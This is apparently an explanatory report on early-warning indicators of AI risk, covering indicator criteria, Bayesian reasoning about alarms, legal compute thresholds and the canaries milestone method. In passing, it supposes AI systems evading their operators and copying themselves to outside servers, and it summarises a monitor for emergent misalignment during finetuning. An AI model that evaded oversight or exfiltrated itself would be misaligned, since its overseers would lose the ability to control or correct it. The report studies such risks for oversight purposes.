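# Early-Warning Indicators of AI Capability and Risk: What Makes Them Useful

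## What an early-warning indicator is and what makes one useful

An early-warning indicator is a measurable quantity or observable event that changes before an outcome people want time to prepare for. A falling barometer signals a storm, and fast growth in household debt can signal a banking crisis. In artificial intelligence (AI), the outcomes that worry researchers and governments include a model giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, AI systems taking over the work of AI research, and loss of control, in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Candidate indicators include the amount of computing used to train a model, scores on capability tests, and counts of incidents in which a system evaded its operators.

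Military intelligence turned the idea into a method. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, traces "indications and warning" to the Cold War, when American analysts watched for the force deployments and equipment build-ups that would come before an attack. Analysts in that tradition distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. "An AI system copies itself to an outside server" is an indicator, and a log file showing that one did so is an indication. Listing the indicators beforehand also lets the people responsible plan their response.

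Central banks introduced statistical testing of early-warning indicators. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, tested whether household debt and cross-border debt give warning of systemic banking crises, and found useful information in both. They could test this because banking crises have happened many times in many countries, so economists can count how often an indicator would have correctly signalled a crisis and how often it would have given a false alarm. There is little comparable data for the AI outcomes that matter most. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence to check anyone's accuracy against. Judgements about an AI indicator therefore rest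 mostly on how it works and only a little on its track record.

An early-warning indicator consists of a measurement, an outcome that the measurement warns of, and someone who can act on the warning. For example, a developer might score each new model on troubleshooting problems from virology laboratories, as a warning of a model that lets a novice produce a dangerous virus. The developer could respond to a high score by adding safeguards or holding the model back. Nobody knows what score should cause concern until the outcome is specified, and even a good prediction has no effect if no one can act on it.

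*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues for judging an indicator by how well it suits the decisions of the official who will use it. That includes how early the official needs the signal and how stable the signal has to be. The two measures that did best by this standard were the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far lending relative to the size of the economy is above its long-run trend, and the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that goes to paying interest and principal. The credit gap did better at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones, so the better choice depends on how much time the regulator needs.

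### Six criteria

Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), training material for intelligence analysts, lists five qualities of a good indicator: observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets conditions for choosing benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. The best models must still score well below the maximum, the research community must accept the benchmark as meaningful, and the tasks must bear on the risk in question. Neither list includes lead time or independence from the party being measured. Warnings about AI seem to need both, and adding them gives six criteria.

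Lead time is the time between an indicator's signal and the outcome. An order for a very large training cluster comes months before the model trained on it, whereas a police report of an AI-assisted attack comes after the harm. Some indicators show that an outcome is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat test scores on AI research tasks as a leading indicator that AI could automate such research, but caution that the scores may have this limitation.

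Specificity means that the indicator does not raise false alarms. A high score on a general chemistry exam is a poor indicator that a model could help someone make chemical weapons, because a model that is only a good chemistry tutor would score just as high.

Measurement should also be cheap and repeatable, so that somebody can run it on every new model and compare the results. A developer can run an automated benchmark on each release within days. An uplift trial, which compares people doing the same task with and without AI help, needs recruits, supervision and often months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls uplift studies and red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system) the most comprehensive evidence available, but uses benchmarks instead because the other methods are expensive and their results apply to one model that will soon be out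 of date. Repeatability also helps developers work with smaller safety margins, since better risk measurement reduces the need for large ones, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). If a test can be wrong by ten points in either direction, a cautious developer has to act when the score is still ten points below the threshold.

An indicator is robust to noise if its reading changes when the underlying quantity changes and otherwise stays the same. An agent's score on a software test can change because engineers rewrote the scaffold, the program that lets the model use tools, even though the model is the same. Tests can also saturate, which means that leading models' scores bunch so closely near the top that the test no longer separates them well. Sarma and colleagues give the history of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43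 percent when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s, where a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of which is more capable. Test questions that leak into training data raise scores even when ability has not risen.

An indicator is independent of developers when its reading does not depend on the goodwill of the company whose model is being tested. Meta once submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public leaderboard LM Arena that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the version it released. Selective reporting is probably a bigger worry than outright manipulation. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results willingly and note that they could omit weak ones or report them selectively, so the unpublished results are not a random sample.

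The last criterion is how well an indicator discriminates between hypotheses. If AI systems began to come up with successful research directions, that would favour the view that AI will soon speed up its own development over the view that human judgement will remain the bottleneck. Another rise in coding scores would fit both views. RAND ties each of its indicators to a disputed question for this reason. Discrimination overlaps with specificity, but specificity concerns whether one particular outcome is coming, and an indicator can show that well without helping to decide between two rival explanations of the trend.

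### Usable lead time

A warning's value depends on its usable lead time, which is the lead time minus the time it takes to measure, report, decide and act.

In an invented example, the quantity crosses its warning level 12 months before the outcome. The developer tests every 3 months, so it may not notice the crossing for up to 3 months. Reporting the result to a regulator takes 2 months, and choosing and carrying out a response takes 4.

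12 − 3 − 2 − 4 = 3 months

In this example, a year's notice leaves three months of slack if the testing delay is as long as possible. If the crossing happens at a random moment, the delay averages half the interval between tests, which would leave 4.5 months. Testing every month instead of every quarter recovers up to two months, as much as eliminating the reporting delay.

If AI progress speeds up, an indicator that used to be useful can become useless even though it is just as accurate. Suppose development runs twice as fast, so that the same signal comes 6 months before the outcome, but the 9 months of delay stay the same. Usable lead time is then minus 3 months, which means the response comes 3 months too late. Chan and colleagues raise the more general concern that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI.

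An indicator can be accurate and still give little warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that sometimes appears in a model after further training on narrow material. The alarm had a false-positive rate of 2 percent. But in the 24 training runs where both the alarm and the danger point occurred, the alarm came early in 4, at the same moment in 16 and late in 4. The median lead was zero steps, so the alarm may be valuable as a detector but gives almost no advance warning.

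Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point and recorded when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence. He compared two warning signs: a fall in training loss, the model's average prediction error, and the formation of the previous-token head, an internal component on which induction depends. Both predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly, with the same rank correlation of 0.977. That correlation doesn't measure how much warning each sign gave. The fall in loss came a median of 50 training steps before induction, while the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before, around 15 percent of the run.

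### Hits, false alarms and Bayes' rule

The hit rate, also called sensitivity, is the probability that an indicator signals when the outcome is coming. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it signals when the outcome is not coming, and specificity is one minus that rate. The likelihood ratio of a signal is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is how many times as likely the signal is when the outcome is coming as when it isn't.

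None of these is the number a decision-maker wants, which is the probability that the outcome is coming, given the signal. Bayes' rule supplies it. Write *p* for the probability before the signal (the prior), *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The probability after the signal (the posterior) is

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI indicator. Suppose the prior is 10 percent, the hit rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 20 percent. In 1,000 such situations, the outcome is coming in 100, and the indicator signals in 80 of those. It also signals in 180 of the 900 situations where the outcome is not coming. So 80 of the 260 signals are correct, which gives a posterior of about 31 percent. The outcome is still more likely not to happen, even after a signal from an indicator that most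 people would call fairly accurate.

If the false-alarm rate falls to 5 percent and nothing else changes, false signals drop from 180 to 45 and the posterior rises to 80 out of 125, or 64 percent. Raising the hit rate to 100 percent, with false alarms still at 20 percent, lifts the posterior only from 31 to about 36 percent. When the outcome is improbable, most of the situations that could set off the indicator are harmless, so the posterior depends mostly on how often the indicator goes off in those situations.

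| Illustrative case (prior 10%) | Likelihood ratio of a signal | Probability after a signal | Probability after no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 20% | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 5% | 16 | 64% | 2.3% |
| Hit rate 100%, false-alarm rate 20% | 5 | 36% | 0% |

The absence of a warning is also informative, as the last column shows, provided the hit rate is high. If developers can withhold bad results, the hit rate isn't high, and the absence of a warning should reassure people much less.

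Whether 31 percent is enough to act on depends on the stakes. A precaution that would fully prevent a loss is worth taking, on average, if the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the probability of the loss. At 31 percent, the loss must be a bit over 3 times the cost, and at 64 percent, about 1.6 times. O'Brien and Wosser, in *An early warning system for systemic banking crises*, choose their variables partly by a "usefulness" score that reflects how policymakers weigh false signals against missed ones. Some writers on AI would accept many false signals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst loss-of-control scenario should compel decision-makers to make it a security priority, which by the same calculation means they judge the loss to be more than 20 times the cost of acting.

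Hit rates and false-alarm rates are hard to measure in practice, partly because they depend on the time window. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the misalignment alarm produced five false positives, all in runs that later crossed the danger threshold. They would count as correct warnings if the alarm were judged on whether it predicts future danger rather than whether it detects present danger.

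The other difficulty is finding harmless cases, in which the outcome does not occur. Howe had to create them, either by removing the repetition that induction depends on from the training data or by building models with too few layers to perform induction. In 10 runs without repetition, the previous-token signal raised no false alarms. He then designed an artificial language in which the previous-token component was useful for other reasons, again blocked induction, and got false alarms in all 10 runs. The indicator and threshold were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the harmless cases. Any false-alarm rate depends on the set of harmless cases used to measure it, and nobody can create such a set for society-wide outcomes.

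### Why the criteria pull against each other

An indicator can't easily meet all six criteria, because improving it on one tends to make it worse on another. These trade-offs result from how outcomes come about.

Indicators that give more lead time tend to be less specific, because early signs can lead to many outcomes. A large training run, for example, can precede a harmless model as well as a dangerous one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful outcome requires four more steps after the first sign appears, and that each step has a 70 percent chance of following the one before. The first sign then leads to the outcome about 24 percent of the time. A sign that appears when only one step remains leads to it 70 percent of the time, but by then most of the warning period is over.

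Indicators closer to the harm itself are more relevant but harder to measure well. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one we care about, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) arranges the main ones in a chain. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. A model's capabilities are a better proxy but take more work to establish. Estimates of risk itself address the right quantity but are still highly unreliable.

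Howe found that reducing false alarms can also conflict with robustness in experiments on grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The forecaster that best suppressed false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs. It failed when he changed the training recipe, because the change disrupted the contextual features it used to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still worked after the change, but it was prone to false alarms when harmless cases resembled real ones. AI developers often change their training recipes, so a monitor tuned on last year's models may be unreliable on newer ones.

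Independent evaluators have less access to information. A laboratory's own staff know the most about how much of its research is done by AI, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that the laboratories are best placed to track it. Outsiders who don't want to rely on a laboratory's word have to measure something more indirect, or measure later.

These conflicts are tendencies, and understanding the mechanism behind an ability can reduce them. In the artificial language where his original alarm had failed, Howe also required the first traces of copying behaviour to be present at the same time. The false alarms disappeared, and the median lead was 1,900 steps. But he was working with tiny models and an ability whose internal workings researchers already understood, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes useful to a weapons maker.

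### Capability and risk

Most published AI indicators measure capability, or what a system can do under test conditions. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on more than capability. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their skill, their willingness to use the model, and how well prepared society is. Risk also depends on safeguards and on exposure, meaning how many people can reach the model and how many targets are open to attack.

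*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks the risk of misuse into the number of actors, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. As an invented example, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 2 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and causing $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If a new model's capabilities raise the chance of success to 3 percent for every group, the expected loss triples to $30 million. If safeguards keep the model away from 45 of the 50 groups, the expected loss is $12 million. The model's capabilities and its scores on capability tests are the same in both cases.

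A capability indicator can therefore overstate risk when the people who would misuse a model cannot get it or would fail for other reasons. It can also understate risk, because harm may become more likely without a new model if someone gets around an existing model's safeguards or writes better tools for it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers monitor such changes outside the company, for example growing use of language models in cybercrime, and keep separate "key control indicators" that track whether safeguards are working. Practice has lagged behind this advice, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for monitoring because the developer tracked only capability levels as indicators of risk.

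Capability is still worth relying on because it usually changes before harm does, and people can test it before release, when a company can still hold the model back. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, set capability thresholds accordingly, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve. Someone then has to keep checking the assumptions that link the thresholds to risk, since a threshold that was prudent when few people could use a model may not be prudent once many can.

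This report next examines nine published indicators and frameworks, chosen for variety. They range from training compute, which is easy to measure and available early but only distantly related to harm, to incident-based warning levels, which are much more closely related to it. Each specifies something to measure or watch for, and their strengths tend to complement each other.

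## Training compute as a warning sign

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 4,000 chips for three months. In practice it would need more chips, because those in a large cluster rarely reach full speed.

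A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for every token, or word fragment, of training text. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

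Developers already estimate a model's training compute before they train it, since they have to budget for the run. Benchmarks can be run only once the model is finished. Outsiders can check part of the compute estimate, because a company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it gives them an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

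### The thresholds in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had crossed at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three US states have since adopted the same threshold in law. The European Union set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
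|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; for companies with over $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
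| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Registration, a published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Published safety protocols and risk assessments, incident reports | Enacted in mid-2026; starts in 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Developers can try to rebut this presumption. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, keeps the threshold and also lets the Commission designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now fine a company up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests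 for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The American laws have converged. New York's act originally covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs, and set a minimum training cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). New York opened its registration portal in November. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress has passed no equivalent, though a bipartisan House draft uses the same threshold.

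### How compute does on the six criteria

Training compute's greatest strength as a warning sign is lead time. Suppose a training run lasts three months and the developer spends three more on further training and testing. A regulator who hears of the run two weeks after it starts has five and a half months before release, whereas a test of the finished model leaves a few weeks at most. The EU AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover systems a company keeps in-house, so the warning could extend to models that are never sold. California makes much less use of this advantage, because its transparency report is not due until the developer releases a model, by which point little lead time remains.

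Compute is also easy to calculate and fairly robust to noise. It cannot saturate as an exam can, and a new scaffold does not change it. There is no standard way to count it, but Heim and Koessler point out that the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equals only six months of growth. RAND's analysts rate the robustness of compute trends as "high".

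A regulator can check training compute independently when a developer rents its chips, by asking the company that supplies them. This check seems much weaker when a developer such as Google owns its data centres, because the regulator then depends on the developer's own count or on outside estimates pieced together from public information.

Compute's specificity is poor because it measures the size of a training run, not what the resulting model can do. Heim and Koessler divide the link between compute and risk into three steps: compute correlates with training loss, training loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each correlation is 0.8, the relationships are linear, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 ×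 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models that took little compute to train. Specialised biology models need roughly a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose ones, according to an estimate Heim and Koessler cite, so the Biden order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a separate threshold made sense, because researchers know much less about how these models improve with scale.

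Training compute also does little to distinguish between hypotheses. Steady growth in training runs fits both the view that scale will keep producing new abilities and the view that the returns are about to run out. Compute is more informative when combined with a measure of ability. If abilities kept rising while training compute stayed flat, the likely cause would be better methods or more computation at the time of use.

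### How a fixed threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. If *r* is 3, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in three years. A model with that ability would then be far below the EU's threshold, even though it would be as capable as the models the threshold originally covered.

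The threefold rate is only an illustration. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities. Maldonado, who raises this objection to the current laws, gives no figure for it. The table shows how much depends on the rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after 3 years (from 10^25) | Time for the need to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
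| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10^22 | 1.4 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, an ability that first appeared in a model trained at California's compute threshold would be achievable at the EU's lower threshold in a little over three years.

More developers can also afford the ability over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at optimistic 2024 rental prices, excluding staff and earlier experiments. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the same ability would cost about $260,000 after three years. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would bring that cost below $100,000.

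The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which found that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025 and projected 357 by 2030, with 239 above 10^26. Many of those models will be ordinary by 2030 standards. The threshold will then cover hundreds of unremarkable models while missing small, efficient ones with worrying abilities.

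It isn't clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler note that gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it, while a growing burden on small companies, or evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless, would be a reason to raise it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, through a legal instrument called a delegated act, but has not done so so far. California is less flexible because legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the legislature has to act on them.

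### Ability that the count misses

The case for compute thresholds relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss falls as its training compute rises. Those laws describe pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of what models can do now comes from later stages of training.

One of those stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained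 with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26, while its official count would hardly change. The 1 percent figure also dates from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with far more reinforcement learning.

California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, and a recital of the EU Act takes a similar approach. This closes part of the gap, but it still counts an operation used for reinforcement learning the same as one used for pre-training, and there is no reason to expect the two to add the same amount of ability.

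Training compute does not include the computation used when a model is run. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them, or if a user runs many attempts and keeps the best. The user decides how much computation to use, perhaps long after release, and the training figure stays the same.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. The small model's total does not include the operations used to train the large one. New York's original bill addressed distillation directly, so the March amendments gave up a real safeguard in return for uniformity.

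A company could also use some of these techniques to avoid regulation on purpose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that firms will stay just below the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that, with a given method, a company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. Their argument is persuasive for pre-training, but much less so for a company that can shift its spending to distillation or to computation at the time of use.

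Heim and Koessler also doubted that later improvements would let small models overtake models pre-trained with many times more compute, since some improvements work better on larger models. They may well be right about the ranking, but whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute level of ability, and a small model can reach the level needed while ranking well behind the leaders.

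### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure, but reply that it should only be used to select models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger light, reversible duties, such as notification and testing, and use capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommends pairing it with capability evaluations. Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out the expensive analysis only if it does.

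Experts are divided even on this modest role. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute. On using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny, respondents from outside industry averaged 0.79 on a scale from −2 to 2, while those from industry averaged −0.17. Companies bear the costs of the scrutiny, which may explain some of the difference. Both the survey and a public consultation found broad agreement that compute should not be the only test.

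The filter argument is a fairly good answer to the complaint about false alarms. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer has to run some tests and complete some paperwork, and the tests can then clear the model. But a dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a new threshold flags 40 models, including all 10. A closer test with a 90 percent hit rate finds 9 of them. A few years later, efficiency gains have put 4 of the 10 below the threshold. The same test now finds 5 or 6, and even a perfect test would find only 6, because the other 4 are never tested. Distillation and heavy use of computation after training also push capable models below the threshold.

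So the reply works only if someone keeps adjusting the threshold or there is another way to catch small models. EU law allows both, since the Commission can amend the threshold and designate a model below it. California would need new legislation to do either, because the final bill excluded every model under the threshold.

A filter also needs to be followed by closer tests, and the EU appears to have few staff to run them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Epoch's projection is right and most of those models reach the European market, each member of staff would have about ten models to cover by 2030. In the American states, crossing the threshold leads mainly to documents that developers write about themselves. These can be useful, but they lack much of the independence that made compute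 attractive as an indicator.

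## Milestone maps: the canaries method and precursory capabilities

Training compute gives early notice of a large model but is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Milestone maps track abilities instead. Their makers list the abilities AI would need before some important outcome, work out which ones make others possible, and watch the ones that most of the others depend on.

In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, proposed a systematic way to draw milestone maps in *Canaries in Technology Mines*. They called the key milestones "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They took the idea from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whose canaries included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, according to a forum post titled *new article from oren etzioni*.

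### From interviews to a map

The organisers first choose an outcome and ask experts what stands in its way. In *Artificial Canaries*, the fuller account of the method, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) advise against asking people for forecasts they aren't trained to make. Machine learning researchers can describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then restate each limitation as a milestone.

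Next, the experts draw a causal graph with arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. The organisers can also choose a stricter reading, in which B is impossible without A. In a more elaborate version, called a fuzzy cognitive map, each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 for how far AI has achieved it, and the arrows can have weights. A computer can then simulate how progress on one milestone spreads to others.

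Finally, the experts pick the canaries. In 2020 these were the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. The 2021 version added bottlenecks, milestones that are the only way to reach something important.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations concerned using language models to manipulate voters. The organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might answer that social bots converse badly, so their targets notice and leave. Language researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the milestones towards more convincing bots, voting where they could not agree. Sentiment analysis, the ability to detect the emotional tone of a text, might be a canary, and regulators could monitor research on it.

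This was a thought experiment, and nobody held the interviews. Chatbots have since become fluent enough to keep people talking, but sentiment analysis was probably no use as a warning. Language models learned to judge tone in the same training that taught them to converse, so a regulator would have had no time to act between the two.

The other illustration used real interviews. Its outcome was high-level machine intelligence, which Cremer and Whittlestone defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. Nine worked in machine learning, and five worked in other areas of computer science and specialised in AI. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one person each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics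 and engineering. Among other things, Cremer asked them what they believed deep learning would never be able to do.

The experts' answers produced 34 milestones. Some concerned language (such as grammar and reading comprehension), reasoning (causal, mathematical and analogical) or learning (such as learning continually or from little data). A few, such as conscious perception, had no agreed test. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's wording and warned that several milestones might be the same problem under different names.

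Cremer and Whittlestone, not the experts they interviewed, drew the map, and they described it as only one of many possible mappings. The 2020 version had two canaries, symbol-like representations and flexible memory. The 2021 version used the same interviews but added a third, positing unobservables. Since the list grew without new evidence, it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever draws the map.

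### The canaries in late 2026

Variable binding, the core of the first canary, is the ability to attach a value to a placeholder, as in algebra. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Language models have passed this milestone. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identified components inside existing models that turn words into abstract symbols and infer rules relating those symbols. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, to follow chains of variable assignments up to four steps long. It learned this without a built-in binding mechanism.

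In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on short sequences that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. Each network saw one complete example and the first two items of another, and had to supply the third. Li and Webb altered the network's internal representation of the role, A or B, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other pattern required. This "flip rate" was near zero after training on 200 different examples and reached 100 percent with 100,000. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbolic work made little difference, and even a much simpler type of network showed the same signs of symbolic mechanisms.

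Varied data was enough, and nobody had to invent a new architecture. Among the original interviewees, the pessimists thought deep learning lacked essential insights, while the optimists expected abilities like variable binding to come from scale. On variable binding, the optimists look right. The canary was useful for distinguishing between these views, but it gave little or no warning, because researchers found the mechanism inside finished models years after those models had begun to write grammatical text.

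Flexible memory, the second canary, is the ability to store, recognise and re-use knowledge. This definition is too loose to settle whether AI has it. A model that keeps notes in a file and consults them later would meet a generous reading, but current systems mostly fail a stricter one that requires the model itself to retain what it learns. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) points out that models lose what they learn during a session once it ends, and *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

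The milestones that were supposed to follow from flexible memory are no clearer. One was continual learning, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that this is not a single capability. In its tests, prompting-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts. Online reinforcement learning handled changed facts best but was sensitive to noisy rewards. Someone using the map would have to decide which of these abilities counts as reaching the milestone.

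The third canary, positing unobservables, means recognising and using concepts that a scene doesn't show, such as number or intention. Whether models can do this depends on the test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on things that people infer at a glance, such as why someone stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1 percent of the 522 questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly. Social questions were the hardest for 21 of the models. But about half of the failures came from misreading something visible, so the score probably understates how well models infer what they can't see. Progress is also fast, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 percent.

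Results on counting are also mixed. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes several counting tasks, the best of six models solved 9 of 85 problems, while people averaged 96.1 percent. *FlowBench* (2026), a later test of spatial reasoning, includes questions about nearness, such as how many objects are close to another. On these questions, GPT-6 Astra outscored people by 85.6 percent to 71.3 percent, although the model and the people answered different subsets.

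| Canary from 2021 | State in late 2026 | What it warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Passed; researchers found the mechanism in existing models in 2025 | Very little, because grammar and mathematical reasoning were already evident |
| Flexible memory | Too vague to judge; lasting memory without retraining is unsolved | Unclear, because the milestones that depend on it are vague too |
| Positing unobservables | Passed on some tests and failed on others | Nothing that anyone can date |

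The list is best read as a record of what experts thought deep learning lacked in 2020. Its weak result is only partial evidence against the canaries method, because two people drew the map as a demonstration and the outcome it mapped was extremely broad. Cremer and Whittlestone expected maps of narrower, nearer outcomes to be more reliable, and said that only trials could show how accurate the method is.

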